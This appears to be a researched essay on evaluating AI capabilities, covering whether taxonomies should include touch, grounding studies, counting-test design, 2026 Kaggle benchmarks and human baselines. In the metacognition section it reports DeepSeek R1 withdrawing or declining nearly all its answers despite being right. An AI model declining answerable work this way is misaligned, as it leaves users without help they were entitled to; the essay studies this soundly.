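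Burnell and colleagues don't give cost as their reason for leaving touch without entries, and it would not be a good one. Cost limits how many tests an evaluator can run, but adding an entry for telling rough surfaces from smooth ones takes only one line, even if nobody can afford to test that ability yet.

### Measuring the mind and not the sensors

Hendrycks and colleagues say they exclude touch because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors. That distinction is real, since a short-sighted person who misreads a road sign is no less intelligent for it, and a robot with a clumsy gripper may have planned its movements well. But eyes and ears are sensors too, so the same reason would apply to sight and hearing.

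Hendrycks and colleagues' visual questions show how an evaluator can test a system's ability to interpret sensory input separately from the quality of its sensors. The system must find a path through a maze, pick out a rotated shape, or choose the trajectory a zipper should follow to close a suitcase. The evaluator supplies the picture, so the system needs no camera. The same approach would work for touch. An evaluator could record the pressure on an artificial fingertip as it moves across two fabrics, give the system both recordings and ask which fabric is rougher. If the recordings were clear, the evaluator could rule out the sensor as the cause of a wrong answer.

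Hendrycks and colleagues also deduct points when a system lacks an input altogether. GPT-4 scored zero in the visual and auditory domains because, they explain, it could not perceive or generate images and had no audio processing. The nearest human equivalents are blindness and deafness, which nobody would treat as a lack of intelligence. Three of the ten points for auditory processing are for the system's own voice, including whether it sounds robotic, which comes close to judging the quality of an actuator.

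Leaving out touch is easier to defend on practical grounds. Anyone is meant to be able to check the tasks by hand, and anyone can upload a picture or a sound recording to a chatbot that accepts them. Few people could record a tactile signal, and most current models couldn't process one. This is a good reason to omit touch from a list meant for use now, but it doesn't show that sight belongs to the mind and touch to the body.

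### Touch and smell in research on human intelligence

CHC theory, from which Hendrycks and colleagues took their domains, includes these senses. In their 2012 version of the theory, Joel Schneider and Kevin McGrew grouped tactile and olfactory abilities with visual and auditory processing as sensory abilities. They placed kinaesthetic abilities, which depend on feeling one's own movements, next to psychomotor abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues, who include McGrew, kept visual and auditory processing from the sensory group but dropped tactile and olfactory abilities.

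The evidence for the four is very uneven, and tactile processing is still unconfirmed in the current version, partly because researchers have rarely tested it. Kyllonen traces the tradition back to Charles Spearman, who in 1904 began analysing correlations among test scores, mostly from school-like tasks. Schools seldom test touch or smell, so these scores could hardly have revealed a factor for either. When John Carroll reviewed the century's factor-analytic studies in 1993, he complained that information on tactile and kinaesthetic factors was meagre. Roberts et al. (1997), in *Charting the Cognitive Sphere*, set out to correct this by combining eight tactile and kinaesthetic measures with 27 measures of cognitive abilities.

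Another reason is that touch tests may not measure a separate ability. In *Biological Versus Psychometric Intelligence*, Pallier, Roberts and Stankov (2000) gave 108 people various touch tasks and established cognitive tests. The touch tasks included three subtests from the Halstead-Reitan battery, which clinicians use to assess the effects of brain damage. Pallier and his co-authors concluded that these subtests measure abilities conceptually equivalent to fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. This is plausible for complex touch tasks, because identifying a hidden shape by touch requires piecing it together from many separate contacts, which a good reasoner will probably do well. If scores on such tasks mostly reflect reasoning, a psychologist learns little from a separate heading for touch.

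The same result doesn't justify leaving touch out of a list for AI. Nearly everyone in such a study can feel the objects, so differences in their scores depend largely on what they do with the sensations. An AI system might reason very well but have no tactile input, and then its reasoning score wouldn't predict how it would do on the touch task.

An evaluator who wanted to test touch would also have fewer existing tests to borrow. Psychologists have long had validated tests of how well people recognise objects by sight, but few of how well they recognise them by touch.

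### Does intelligence depend on particular senses?

The case for listing touch would be much stronger if general intelligence depended on it. The best-known argument that it might comes from the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese using only a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner could follow definitions forever without learning what any word refers to. Harnad argued that some words have to connect to things in the world through the senses and action, and that other words can then get their meaning from these.

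Harnad applies the argument to language models in *Language writ large*, a dialogue with ChatGPT. He holds that these models have no sensorimotor grounding, which lets people connect words to the things they refer to. He accepts that their output is often indistinguishable from a person's, and suggests that some of its apparent depth could come from constraints inherent in human language at a very large scale.

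Even if Harnad is right, his argument shows only that a system needs some contact with the world, not which senses have to provide it. A robot with a camera and an arm, but no sense of smell, could already connect words to things instead of only to other words. Bodily senses may not be the only way to ground a concept, either. According to *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, researchers have proposed that regularities in the environment, such as the constant downward pull of gravity, also shape how people ground their concepts.

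In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Ellie Pavlick treats the role of grounding in human meaning as an open question. She suggests checking whether the concepts of a system trained only on language differ measurably from those of a grounded one. If they don't, she argues, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters to meaning. This is a useful test of understanding, but two systems with identical concepts could still differ in what they can perceive.

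People blind from birth provide some evidence about the effect of missing one sense. Earlier studies, which Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) cite in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found that people born with limited vision represent and respond to colour concepts much as sighted people do. Language and the remaining senses can evidently teach them a good deal of what they would otherwise learn by looking. Their example also counts against treating vision as a requirement for general intelligence, because a well-educated adult who has never been able to see would fail most of the visual entries on both lists, yet is as much an example of general intelligence as anyone else.

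But people who cannot see can usually still hear and touch, and they have spent their lives moving around and handling things. Their success is therefore weak evidence about a system that learns from text alone.

### How language models rate sensory words

Xu and colleagues tested language models on this question more directly. They used about 4,442 words that people had rated on 18 dimensions in two large surveys, the Glasgow Norms, with 829 participants, and the Lancaster Norms, with 3,500. Seven dimensions did not directly concern the senses or movement, including how positive, exciting or easy to imagine a word is. Six measured how much people experience something by touch, hearing, smell, sight, taste or sensations inside the body. One question, for example, was how much people experience "flower" by smelling. The other five dimensions measured how much people experience something through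 actions of the leg, arm, mouth, torso or the rest of the head.

Xu and colleagues gave matching instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, and ran each model four times. People often disagree about such ratings, so the researchers did not expect any model's ratings to agree perfectly with a person's. They correlated each model's ratings with those of individual people, then compared these correlations with those between pairs of people. They counted a match when they found no credible evidence that the model's ratings agreed with people's less than people's ratings agreed with one another.

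| Dimensions | Comparisons (dimensions × models) | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Not directly sensory or motor | 7 × 4 = 28 | 16 (57%) |
| Sensory | 6 × 4 = 24 | 4 (17%) |
| Motor | 5 × 4 = 20 | 2 (10%) |

GPT-4 accounted for all six of the sensory and motor matches. It also matched people on all seven of the other dimensions, while GPT-3.5 matched them on four, Gemini on three and PaLM on two.

Comparing one dimension at a time can miss how the dimensions combine. People may give pasta and roses similar ratings for smell but still think pasta is much more similar to noodles than to roses. Xu and colleagues therefore also treated each word's ratings as coordinates and measured the distances between words. They checked whether words that were close together for people were also close together for the models. Agreement was again highest on the dimensions unrelated to the senses or movement. For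 OpenAI's models, it was 0.13 standard deviations lower on the sensory dimensions and 1.87 lower on the motor ones. For Google's models, it was more than two standard deviations lower on both.

These results suggest that some of what people know about things is hard to learn from language. Xu and colleagues say the motor ratings may be especially poor because people describe movements less often in words, or because concepts of movement depend more on having a body. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. If descriptions are scarce, a developer could supply more of them, but if a body is necessary, more text would not be enough.

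The touch ratings are harder to explain by missing senses. GPT-4 learned from text and images only, yet its touch ratings agreed with those of individual people slightly better than people agreed with each other, by 0.43 standard deviations. Its hearing ratings agreed with people's less well than people agreed with each other, by 1.11 standard deviations. If missing senses were the whole explanation, GPT-4 should have done about as badly on touch as on hearing.

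GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone. Xu and colleagues think the images may have helped with touch, because people who rate something as strongly visual also tend to rate it as something they can touch. How closely each dimension goes with sight in human ratings explained about 70% of the variation across dimensions in improvement from the older model to the newer one for OpenAI, but only about 26% for Google. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), gives the underlying correlations for two dimensions. GPT-3.5's ratings for sight correlated with people's at 0.27 and GPT-4's at 0.76, while for leg movements the correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.58.

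In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) welcome language models as a tool for separating the contributions of language and the senses. In principle this is a great advantage over studying people, because a researcher could train two models that differ only in whether they are trained on images. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed in other ways too, and OpenAI has published few details of their training, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with images.

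The four models are also several generations old. *The Grounding Gap* (May 2026) tested 21 leading commercial and open models by asking for properties of abstract concepts instead of ratings. It still reports a large and consistent difference between models and people. So newer models have not closed the gap on every kind of test, although abstract concepts are a harder case than flowers.

### What a better rating would prove

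A model's sensory ratings can improve greatly without the model gaining a sense. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on human ratings of words. They then compared the distances between words for the model and for people, much as Xu and colleagues had done. For English words, the correlation between the two sets of distances rose from 0.192 to 0.724. For touch ratings alone, the correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.83.

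When Wu and colleagues trained the model on Dutch ratings instead, its correlation for English words still rose to 0.577, so it had learned more than a list of English answers. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's ratings for movement improved too. Training on a question-and-answer version of the task worked much less well, with no improvement on five of the 11 sensory and motor dimensions, including hearing and smell. How well a model appears to understand a sense can therefore depend on whether the evaluator's questions resemble the model's training.

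Ambiguous words also make it harder to compare people's ratings with models' ratings. A single rating for "bat" has to cover both the animal and the sports equipment, which people experience very differently. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* provides ratings for ambiguous words in context, which would allow a fairer comparison.

Even perfect ratings would not show whether a system can perceive anything. A model that rates "velvet" as people do has learned something about how velvet feels to them, but it may have no way to tell velvet from sandpaper by touch. In DeepMind's taxonomy, knowing that velvet is soft would belong under semantic memory, and detecting its texture would belong under perception if the taxonomy had any entries for touch. A robot might sort fabrics accurately by feel without knowing their names. Evaluators need separate tests for knowledge about textures and the ability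 to detect them, whichever side of the grounding debate is right.

A taxonomy can list a sense without showing that intelligence requires it. Burnell and colleagues already accept that a system may behave intelligently without every modality. To apply that principle consistently, they could list abilities for touch and smell and state that these apply only to systems meant to have those senses. A text-based assistant would not need to pass a test of surface texture, but the test would be as relevant to a robot that handles fruit as visual counting is to a system that monitors crowds.

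## Turning listed abilities into tests

DeepMind's taxonomy defines visual counting in one line and gives no range of numbers, time limit or margin of error. An evaluator has to supply these before writing questions. One reasonable standard is that, in pictures containing 1 to 50 objects of a named kind, the system gives the exact number at least as often as a typical adult does. If evaluators settle the standard in advance, they can't lower it after seeing the scores.

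Burnell and colleagues set five requirements for the tasks in an evaluation suite. Each task should target a specific ability. Evaluators should hold out the questions, keeping them private so developers can't train on them. An independent party should verify the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in how hard people find them, and in their structure and format.

### Testing counting without rewarding guesses

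Targeting is the hardest requirement to meet for visual counting, because a system can often give the right number without counting. For example, a model asked to count the fingers on a hand can recognise the hand and answer "five" because hands usually have five fingers. That answer relies on object recognition and semantic memory, which the taxonomy lists separately from counting.

Suppose an evaluator collects 100 photographs of things that come in familiar numbers. A model that always answers with the familiar number would score 100%. The evaluator then edits every picture to add or remove one finger, wheel or player. The same model scores zero on the edited pictures, while a system that counts does about as well as before. Reporting the two scores separately shows this difference, which a combined score of 50% would partly hide.

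*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on altered pictures of familiar things, such as an Adidas-like logo with four stripes instead of three. The models averaged about 17% accuracy on the counting questions. Removing the backgrounds raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, so the backgrounds had apparently been prompting the models to give the familiar number. On a test made only of ordinary photographs, the models could have scored well by giving that number without counting.

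An easier check is to ask the questions without the pictures. If a model can answer "How many wheels does the bicycle have?" with no image, the evaluator should drop or change that item. The evaluator should also check how often each answer occurs. If 60 of 100 pictures show two objects, a model can score 60% by answering "two" every time.

A system can also fail a counting test for reasons unrelated to counting. Plain dots on a white background help separate these failures from counting errors because the dots are easy to recognise. A system that counts 20 dots correctly but not 20 people in a crowd probably has trouble picking out the people.

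### Difficulty, format and secrecy

People can see at a glance that a picture contains three dots, but they have to count forty. A visual counting test needs both kinds of picture. Easy items can reveal mistakes no person would make, and harder ones can separate systems that get all the easy ones right.

The answer format also affects scores. Random guessing scores about 25% on questions with four options, but only about 2% when the system must type a number from 1 to 50. An evaluator could ask for a number in some items, ask whether there are more cups than saucers in others, and have the system mark each object in the rest. If a system does well only when it can choose from a list, its score on those items reflects the format more than its ability to count.

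Test photographs are hard to keep private because a picture taken from the web may already be in a model's training data, perhaps with a caption that gives the answer. New photographs or computer-generated scenes avoid this. Evaluators can also publish some items and keep others private. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) describes a set of 2,700 difficult academic questions released to researchers and a private set that the organisers use to check for overfitting. A system has overfitted if it does well on the questions it trained on but noticeably worse on similar new ones.

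Outsiders can't see mistakes in private test items, which is one reason to bring in an independent checker. For visual counting, the checker would count the objects in every picture without seeing the answer key, and would soon find ambiguities the evaluator had missed, such as whether a reflection in a mirror counts as a second person, or whether a face on a poster does. When two careful people give different answers, the evaluator should reword the question or drop it.

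Evaluators also need to ask each question more than once, because generative AI systems can give different answers to the same prompt. Burnell and colleagues list this randomness as one of three main sources of uncertainty in a score, along with the quality of the tasks and whether they isolate the intended ability. If a system counts correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of being right ten times in a row.

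Google DeepMind built a benchmark around this kind of reliability. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced its 544 prompts in November 2026. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the benchmark checks whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time. The organisers also offered $50,000 for tasks that leading models still fail.

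### The 2026 Kaggle contest

DeepMind's Kaggle contest offered $200,000 for tests of the five faculties that the organisers thought most lacked them: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues gave entrants from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to build their tests on Kaggle's platform and run them on a range of leading models. The contest had no track for perception, so a test of touch, for example, had no obvious place in it.

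Perception already has useful benchmarks, but Burnell and colleagues warn that many of the best benchmarks in all areas are fully public. By their standard, an area can have many tests and still need new ones. The contest organisers had to choose, and it was sensible to start with faculties that have few tests, but leaving perception out doesn't mean that it needs no new tests.

Turn Bench, a set of simple games described in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* (2026), was one of the winners of the executive functions track. Its two creators also entered the metacognition track, where they judged a model by its decisions because a model can report sensible confidence levels and then act in ways that don't reflect them.

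In the first group, Farm Games, a player gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically. The goal changes partway through, so the player may have to abandon a half-built farm. In one game Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, wrote that committing to the farm had been a "critical mistake", but then decided it had to finish what it had started and kept building.

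The second group, Battle Games, resembles a very simple Pokémon battle. Each side has three creatures, and the player must discover which are effective against which opponents. In one game, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B model found an excellent match-up on its third turn, then spent about ten more turns testing worse ones. By the time it stopped testing, the game had reversed the rules. Five people tried the games and found them easy.

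These failures are more informative than a low score, since an evaluator can see the turn on which a model stopped adapting. But the games still require several abilities at once. A model might lose because it forgot an earlier result, planned badly or did the arithmetic wrong, and an evaluator couldn't tell which from the final score alone.

Cost also influenced the design. A full run covered eight variants with 100 scenarios each, and a game could last more than 20 turns, with the model writing paragraphs of reasoning on every turn. The creators therefore ended a game once the model could no longer win. In Farm Games, they also awarded a win as soon as the model switched to the right strategy, because models that switched nearly always went on to win. As a result, the test rewards changing a plan more than carrying it out.

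Turn Bench's creators acknowledge that it doesn't closely resemble the work people want models to do, and that they haven't shown that scores stay stable when the prompts are reworded. They also worry that a poor score could come from a prompt that failed to bring out a model's best performance.

Another winner, GAUGE, also tests what models do when they are unsure. Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026) reports that two of the company's researchers won one of the four grand prizes with this benchmark. They tested eight models in three stages on mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. GAUGE compares how uncertain a model claims to be with whether it then declines to answer. The press release gives no scores, so it is evidence of what GAUGE was designed to measure, not of how well the models did.

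Another executive functions entry, described in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, is a planning benchmark that varies in difficulty while keeping the same format. Models assign employees to shifts, with between 105 and 3,360 slots to fill. A conventional optimisation program finds the best possible schedule, so the evaluator can give partial credit on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
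|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |
| Average of all models tested | 81.5 | 58.3 | 28.6 |

GPT-5.4 was far ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on the medium problems and well behind it on the large ones. An evaluator who tested only one size could have ranked either model first, depending on the size.

### The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery

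*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tests a similar gap between knowing and acting, but uses the same measure across several kinds of task. The battery has 524 items in six groups. Five correspond to the contest's five faculties, and the sixth, which Cacioli developed during the contest, concerns decisions a model makes before it answers.

The design follows a distinction that the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens drew in 1990. Monitoring is judging how well one's own thinking is going, and control is changing what one does as a result. A student who suspects an answer is wrong but leaves it on the page has monitored without controlling.

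After each answer in the first five groups, the model must choose whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet that it is correct. Cacioli's main measure is the withdraw delta:

share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of correct answers withdrawn.

If a model gets 80 of 100 items right, then withdraws 10 of its 20 wrong answers and 8 of its 80 correct ones, its withdraw delta is 50% − 10% = 40 percentage points. A model that withdraws all of its answers or none of them scores zero.

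Cacioli ran the battery once on each of 20 models and found three patterns. Five models, including Gemini 3 Flash, kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. Eight withdrew wrong answers much more often than correct ones, and the gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 39.4 points. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, though almost all of them were correct. The remaining six models fell between these patterns.

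Gemini 3 Flash had the highest overall task score of the 20, at 0.943, but it almost never withdrew a mistake. A developer who looked only at task scores would have no reason to suspect this. This is the best argument for testing metacognition separately, particularly for a system meant to pass difficult cases to a person.

The most striking failures came from six items designed to mislead. Seventeen models got all six wrong, and kept and bet on every answer. If these items had two options each, as most of the published examples do, a model that guessed would get all six wrong one time in 64. So the 17 models were probably following the same misleading clue.

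Across the models in Cacioli's rankings, the correlation between accuracy and metacognition was 0.16, which suggests that accuracy is a poor predictor of whether a model will withdraw its mistakes. Cacioli describes the two rankings as largely inverted, but an inverted ranking would produce a strongly negative correlation. The description does fit some individual models, such as GLM-5, which ranked first for accuracy and ninth for metacognition, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which ranked 13th and second.

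Another difficulty is that accurate models make few mistakes, so there is little evidence about how they handle them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 97.7% on the 88 executive function items, which implies two wrong answers. Its withdraw delta on those items was 93 points, which is what it would get by withdrawing both wrong answers and six of the 86 correct ones. If it had kept one of the wrong answers, the delta would have been about 43, lowering its average over five groups by ten points and moving it from first place to fourth. Harder items would produce more errors and so make the measure steadier.

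In the sixth group, a model can answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. A hint can never earn more than half a point, so a model that is more than 50% sure of its answer should always answer directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 98.6% of the items directly and scored 0.91. Cacioli treats a model that nearly always answers directly as barely regulating itself, but Sonnet's high score makes this look more like a sensible policy. DeepSeek R1 declined 98.6% of the items, and its score of 0.253 mostly reflects refusals.

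Cacioli also compared models of different sizes on the metacognition items. The withdraw delta rose with size in the GPT-5.4 family, fell in the Qwen models and hardly changed in the Gemma models. These trends are tentative because each family had only three models and the largest Qwen model was specialized for coding. Still, they are evidence against assuming that metacognition improves automatically as models get bigger.

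The battery meets some of DeepMind's requirements better than others. Cacioli registered the hypotheses and methods for the first five groups before collecting data, and used a wide variety of tasks. But all the items are public, so later models may have trained on them. The 20 models have yet to be compared with people, so nobody can place them on a human scale.

### Current tests of sight and hearing

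Researchers have continued to write perception tests outside the contest. BabyVision, a benchmark published in January 2026, has 388 items that test basic visual skills while relying as little as possible on language. Adults averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, below the level of six-year-olds. Developers have since released several generations of models, so that score does not describe the best systems now.

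BabyVision's items fall into four groups: telling similar things apart, following lines or paths, understanding space, and recognising patterns. They overlap with the entries in DeepMind's taxonomy for shape detection, depth perception and locating objects. Following one line through a tangle has no close equivalent there, even though people do it easily. Comparing a benchmark with a taxonomy can therefore suggest abilities that either one has missed.

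For hearing, STAR-Bench (2025) tests low-level abilities such as judging pitch, loudness and the direction of a sound, and more complex reasoning about where and when sounds occur. It found large gaps between people and most of the 19 models tested. STAR-Bench also checked whether models needed to hear the sounds by replacing the recordings with written descriptions. Accuracy dropped by 31.5 percentage points on questions about timing and 35.2 on questions about space. On earlier benchmarks the same change made little difference, so a model could have answered many of their questions from a good caption.

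This resembles the problem of guessing a number from context. In both cases, the evaluator removes the sensory information and checks whether the score stays high. If it does, the test mostly measures knowledge or language.

A coverage matrix shows which combinations of ability and modality have a test. The one below covers part of the perception faculty in DeepMind's taxonomy, for a hypothetical suite made up of these two benchmarks and the counting test by Vo and colleagues.

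| Ability | Vision | Hearing | Text | Touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Vo and colleagues | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Judging location | BabyVision | STAR-Bench | Not listed | Not listed |
| Judging intensity (brightness, loudness, pressure) | Listed, no test | STAR-Bench | Not listed | Not listed |
| Understanding language | Listed, no test | Listed, no test | Listed, no test | Not listed |

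Evaluators should keep the two kinds of gap separate. They can fill a "Listed, no test" cell by finding or writing a test. For a "Not listed" cell, they first have to decide whether the ability belongs in the taxonomy. An evaluator might well want to add counting by ear, which people do when a clock strikes, but not judging the brightness of a text, which would make no sense.

A filled cell can also mislead, because it shows that a test exists, not that the test is good. For example, the counting test by Vo and colleagues uses familiar subjects with unexpected details, so a system could pass it and still miscount the people in a crowd. A more useful matrix would also record whether each test's items are private, who has checked them, how many there are and when the evaluator last ran the test.

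### Does the test measure the ability it is named after?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. A counting test has poor construct validity if a model can pass it by recognising hands and answering "five" without counting the fingers, however carefully the evaluator has checked the answers.

In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine learning and natural language processing conferences, with help from 29 expert reviewers. They found common weaknesses in how researchers defined what they wanted to measure, chose tasks and scored the results. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models.

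Even a simple counting test needs enough pictures to tell two systems apart. Suppose one system gets 82 of 100 pictures right and another gets 78. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if the evaluator drew new pictures, is about 5.7 percentage points. That is larger than the four-point gap, so the evaluator has little reason to think that the first system counts better. With 1,000 pictures and the same percentages, the standard error falls to about 1.8 points, and the gap is much stronger evidence of a real difference.

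But if all the pictures had the same flaw, such as showing only ordinary hands, adding more would only measure the wrong ability more precisely. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers define the ability first and test only that ability. They also ask researchers to study the errors models make and explain why the chosen tasks represent the ability.

One sample item that Cacioli published shows why errors deserve a closer look. It introduces three made-up objects: a "blicket" (round, red and smooth), a "dax" (square, blue and rough) and a "wug" (triangular, green and soft). It then describes a "fep" as star-shaped, yellow and bumpy, and asks which of two other objects is more likely to be a fep, one that is star-shaped but orange and fuzzy or one that is yellow and bumpy but circular. The sample answer is the star-shaped one.

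The learner is meant to realise that shape decides the name. Yet the three earlier objects differ in shape, colour and texture, so the item as printed gives no more support to shape than to colour or texture. A model could reasonably choose the object that shares two of the three features. People might well choose the star, since they often use shape to name things, but then the item would test whether a model shares a human habit. Other items in the battery may supply more evidence for the rule. An evaluator would have to read the wrong answers to find out whether models had failed to learn or had learned something different.

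Another way to check validity is to measure the same ability by a second method. In earlier work on four smaller models, Cacioli measured a model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to its words, without asking it to keep or withdraw anything. The most accurate models again did worst at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones. This gives the withdraw delta some support, but the two studies used different models and questions, and accuracy and the delta were nearly unrelated in the battery. Cacioli plans to apply both methods to the same items, which would be a much stronger check.

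### Testing a model or a whole system

An evaluator also has to decide which parts of an AI system to test. A company's AI product usually combines a model with a harness, the software that supplies the model's instructions, manages its memory and connects it to tools. In the shift-scheduling test, the score reflects the model's planning if the model writes the schedule itself. But a model that can run code might call an optimisation program like the one that produced the answer key and get a perfect score with very little planning.

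Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be impossible to separate. A score for the bare model would also be a poor guide to the product that people use. The researchers accept the awkward consequence that a model can appear more intelligent because someone has built better software around it, much as a person might with a calculator.

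The choice of harness can have a very large effect on a model's score. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, describes ARC-AGI-3 as a set of unfamiliar environments resembling video games, in which a system must explore, work out the goal and plan its actions. Some of the games are hidden to prevent memorisation. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in September 2026, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

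Context is the information available to a model while it works, and managing it means deciding what to keep, shorten or discard. In a long game, these decisions could determine whether the model still has a useful observation from 50 moves earlier. So the 37-point difference, which can't come from a better model, may well come from better use of what the model had already seen.

ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the score for comparing Astra with other companies' models, since they can all run in the standard harness. This is the right choice for ranking models. Someone deciding what an Astra-based product could do would learn more from the 99.9% score, if the product includes the same features. Both scores depend on software as well as the model, because even the standard harness makes some strategies easier than others.

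To interpret the two scores, anyone using a taxonomy must also decide whether to credit an ability to the model or to the whole system. If the harness keeps track of earlier moves, the whole system deserves credit for memory, and DeepMind's approach would give it that credit regardless of which part kept the record. Hendrycks and colleagues would be more suspicious, since they want to know whether a strength in one area is hiding a weakness in another. An evaluator can serve both purposes by running the test with and without the harness and publishing both scores. The report should also include cost, because a harness can improve results by calling the model many more times. ARC Prize reported cost for its 2025 contest, where the winning entry scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.20 per task.

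For some abilities, tools change what the test measures. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a historical knowledge test, where a system that can search the internet may answer every question without remembering the events. The evaluator would then be measuring its ability to search. Visual counting has the same problem if a system can send the picture to an object-counting program. The answer may be good enough for a company that monitors crowds, but the evaluator should record it as a result for the system with that tool. Burnell and colleagues add that people who take the test for comparison should have the same tools.

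## Comparing systems with people and combining the results

A system that counts correctly in 84 of 100 pictures could be better or worse at visual counting than most adults. To find out, an evaluator needs a human baseline, meaning scores from a defined sample of people who took the same tests under the same conditions.

### Whom to test, and how

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school degree. They want a broad sample, but also want to know how systems will perform in real situations, which often require knowledge that people gain in adulthood or through schooling.

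The education requirement can change the result. Suppose a system outscores 40% of the adults who finished upper secondary school and 70% of those who didn't. If a quarter of adults didn't finish, the system outscores 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 70% = 47.5% of all adults. Either figure could appear in a headline about "human-level" AI, so evaluators have to say which group they used.

Researchers often test whoever they can reach. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete without writing out their reasoning, recruited people through the researchers' professional networks. Its baseline has 31 participation records, some of which may belong to the same person. The researchers used only the 495 correct attempts, out of 733, to estimate how long each problem takes a person. This sample may be adequate for timing tasks, but acquaintances of AI researchers do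 not represent adults in general well.

Online platforms can supply more people. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers used Prolific to recruit 424 participants who had experience evaluating AI models. They paid £15 an hour, disabled copy and paste, and used attention checks to exclude careless participants. People could search the internet and use AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. This rule makes sense in a study of how people and AI can work together, but if an evaluator used the same scores to judge whether a system had reached human level, the comparison would be partly between one AI system and another.

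Quotas and weighting can bring a sample closer to the population. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) uses questionnaire answers from 500 US residents on a commercial online panel. The researchers set quotas for demographic groups and removed people who answered implausibly fast or gave the same answer throughout. They then weighted the rest to match official population figures for race, age, income, gender, region and education. For example, if people over 60 made up 10% of a sample but 20% of the population, weighting would make each of their answers count double. Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as panel members' familiarity with online tests.

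Burnell and colleagues want people to have the same instructions, examples and answer format as the system, as well as the same tools. Small differences can affect the comparison. People will count a crowd less accurately in ten seconds than in two minutes, so a strict time limit for people alone could make a mediocre system look excellent. Tests of touch would be harder to arrange than any of these studies, because online participants can't feel a fabric in the evaluator's laboratory.

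No human baseline is perfect, so readers need to know how the evaluator collected it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, developers should report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and any differences between the human test and the AI test. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and justify another point of comparison, such as expert judgement. These requirements would also suit a counting test.

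Many published human baselines would not meet these standards. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Kevin Wei and others that found small or convenience samples, different questions for people and models, and no reporting of uncertainty.

### How many people a 99th-percentile claim needs

Only 1% of a population stands above its 99th percentile. A random sample of 100 people will contain one of them on average, and about 37% of such samples will contain none (0.99¹⁰⁰). A claim that a system has reached the 99th percentile would then depend on the score of one person, who may have performed below their usual level or may not be in the sample.

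The table shows how the estimate becomes more precise as the sample grows. In each row, the system outscores 99% of the people sampled. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole population that the system outscores.

| People in the sample | Expected number above the 99th percentile | Plausible share of the population outscored |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 94.6% to almost 100% |
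| 1,000 | 10 | 98.2% to 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 98.8% to 99.2% |

Even if the system outscored all 100 people, some of the population could still be better than it. If 3% were better, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰).

Claims about the middle of the range need fewer people. If a system outscores 50 people out of 100, the interval runs from about 40% to 60%, which is enough to show that the system is neither among the best performers nor among the worst. An evaluator might need thousands of people to narrow the interval at the top end, and a suite that covers ten faculties could take each person ten hours. At Prolific rates of £15 an hour, pay alone would cost £1.5 million for 10,000 participants.

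Burnell and colleagues recognise that even a very representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability, and call for further scrutiny of any system that reaches the 99th percentile in all ten faculties. They mention a stricter standard, matching the best person in the sample on every faculty, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The best score in a sample also tends to rise as more people take the test, so the same system could pass against 100 people and fail against 10,000.

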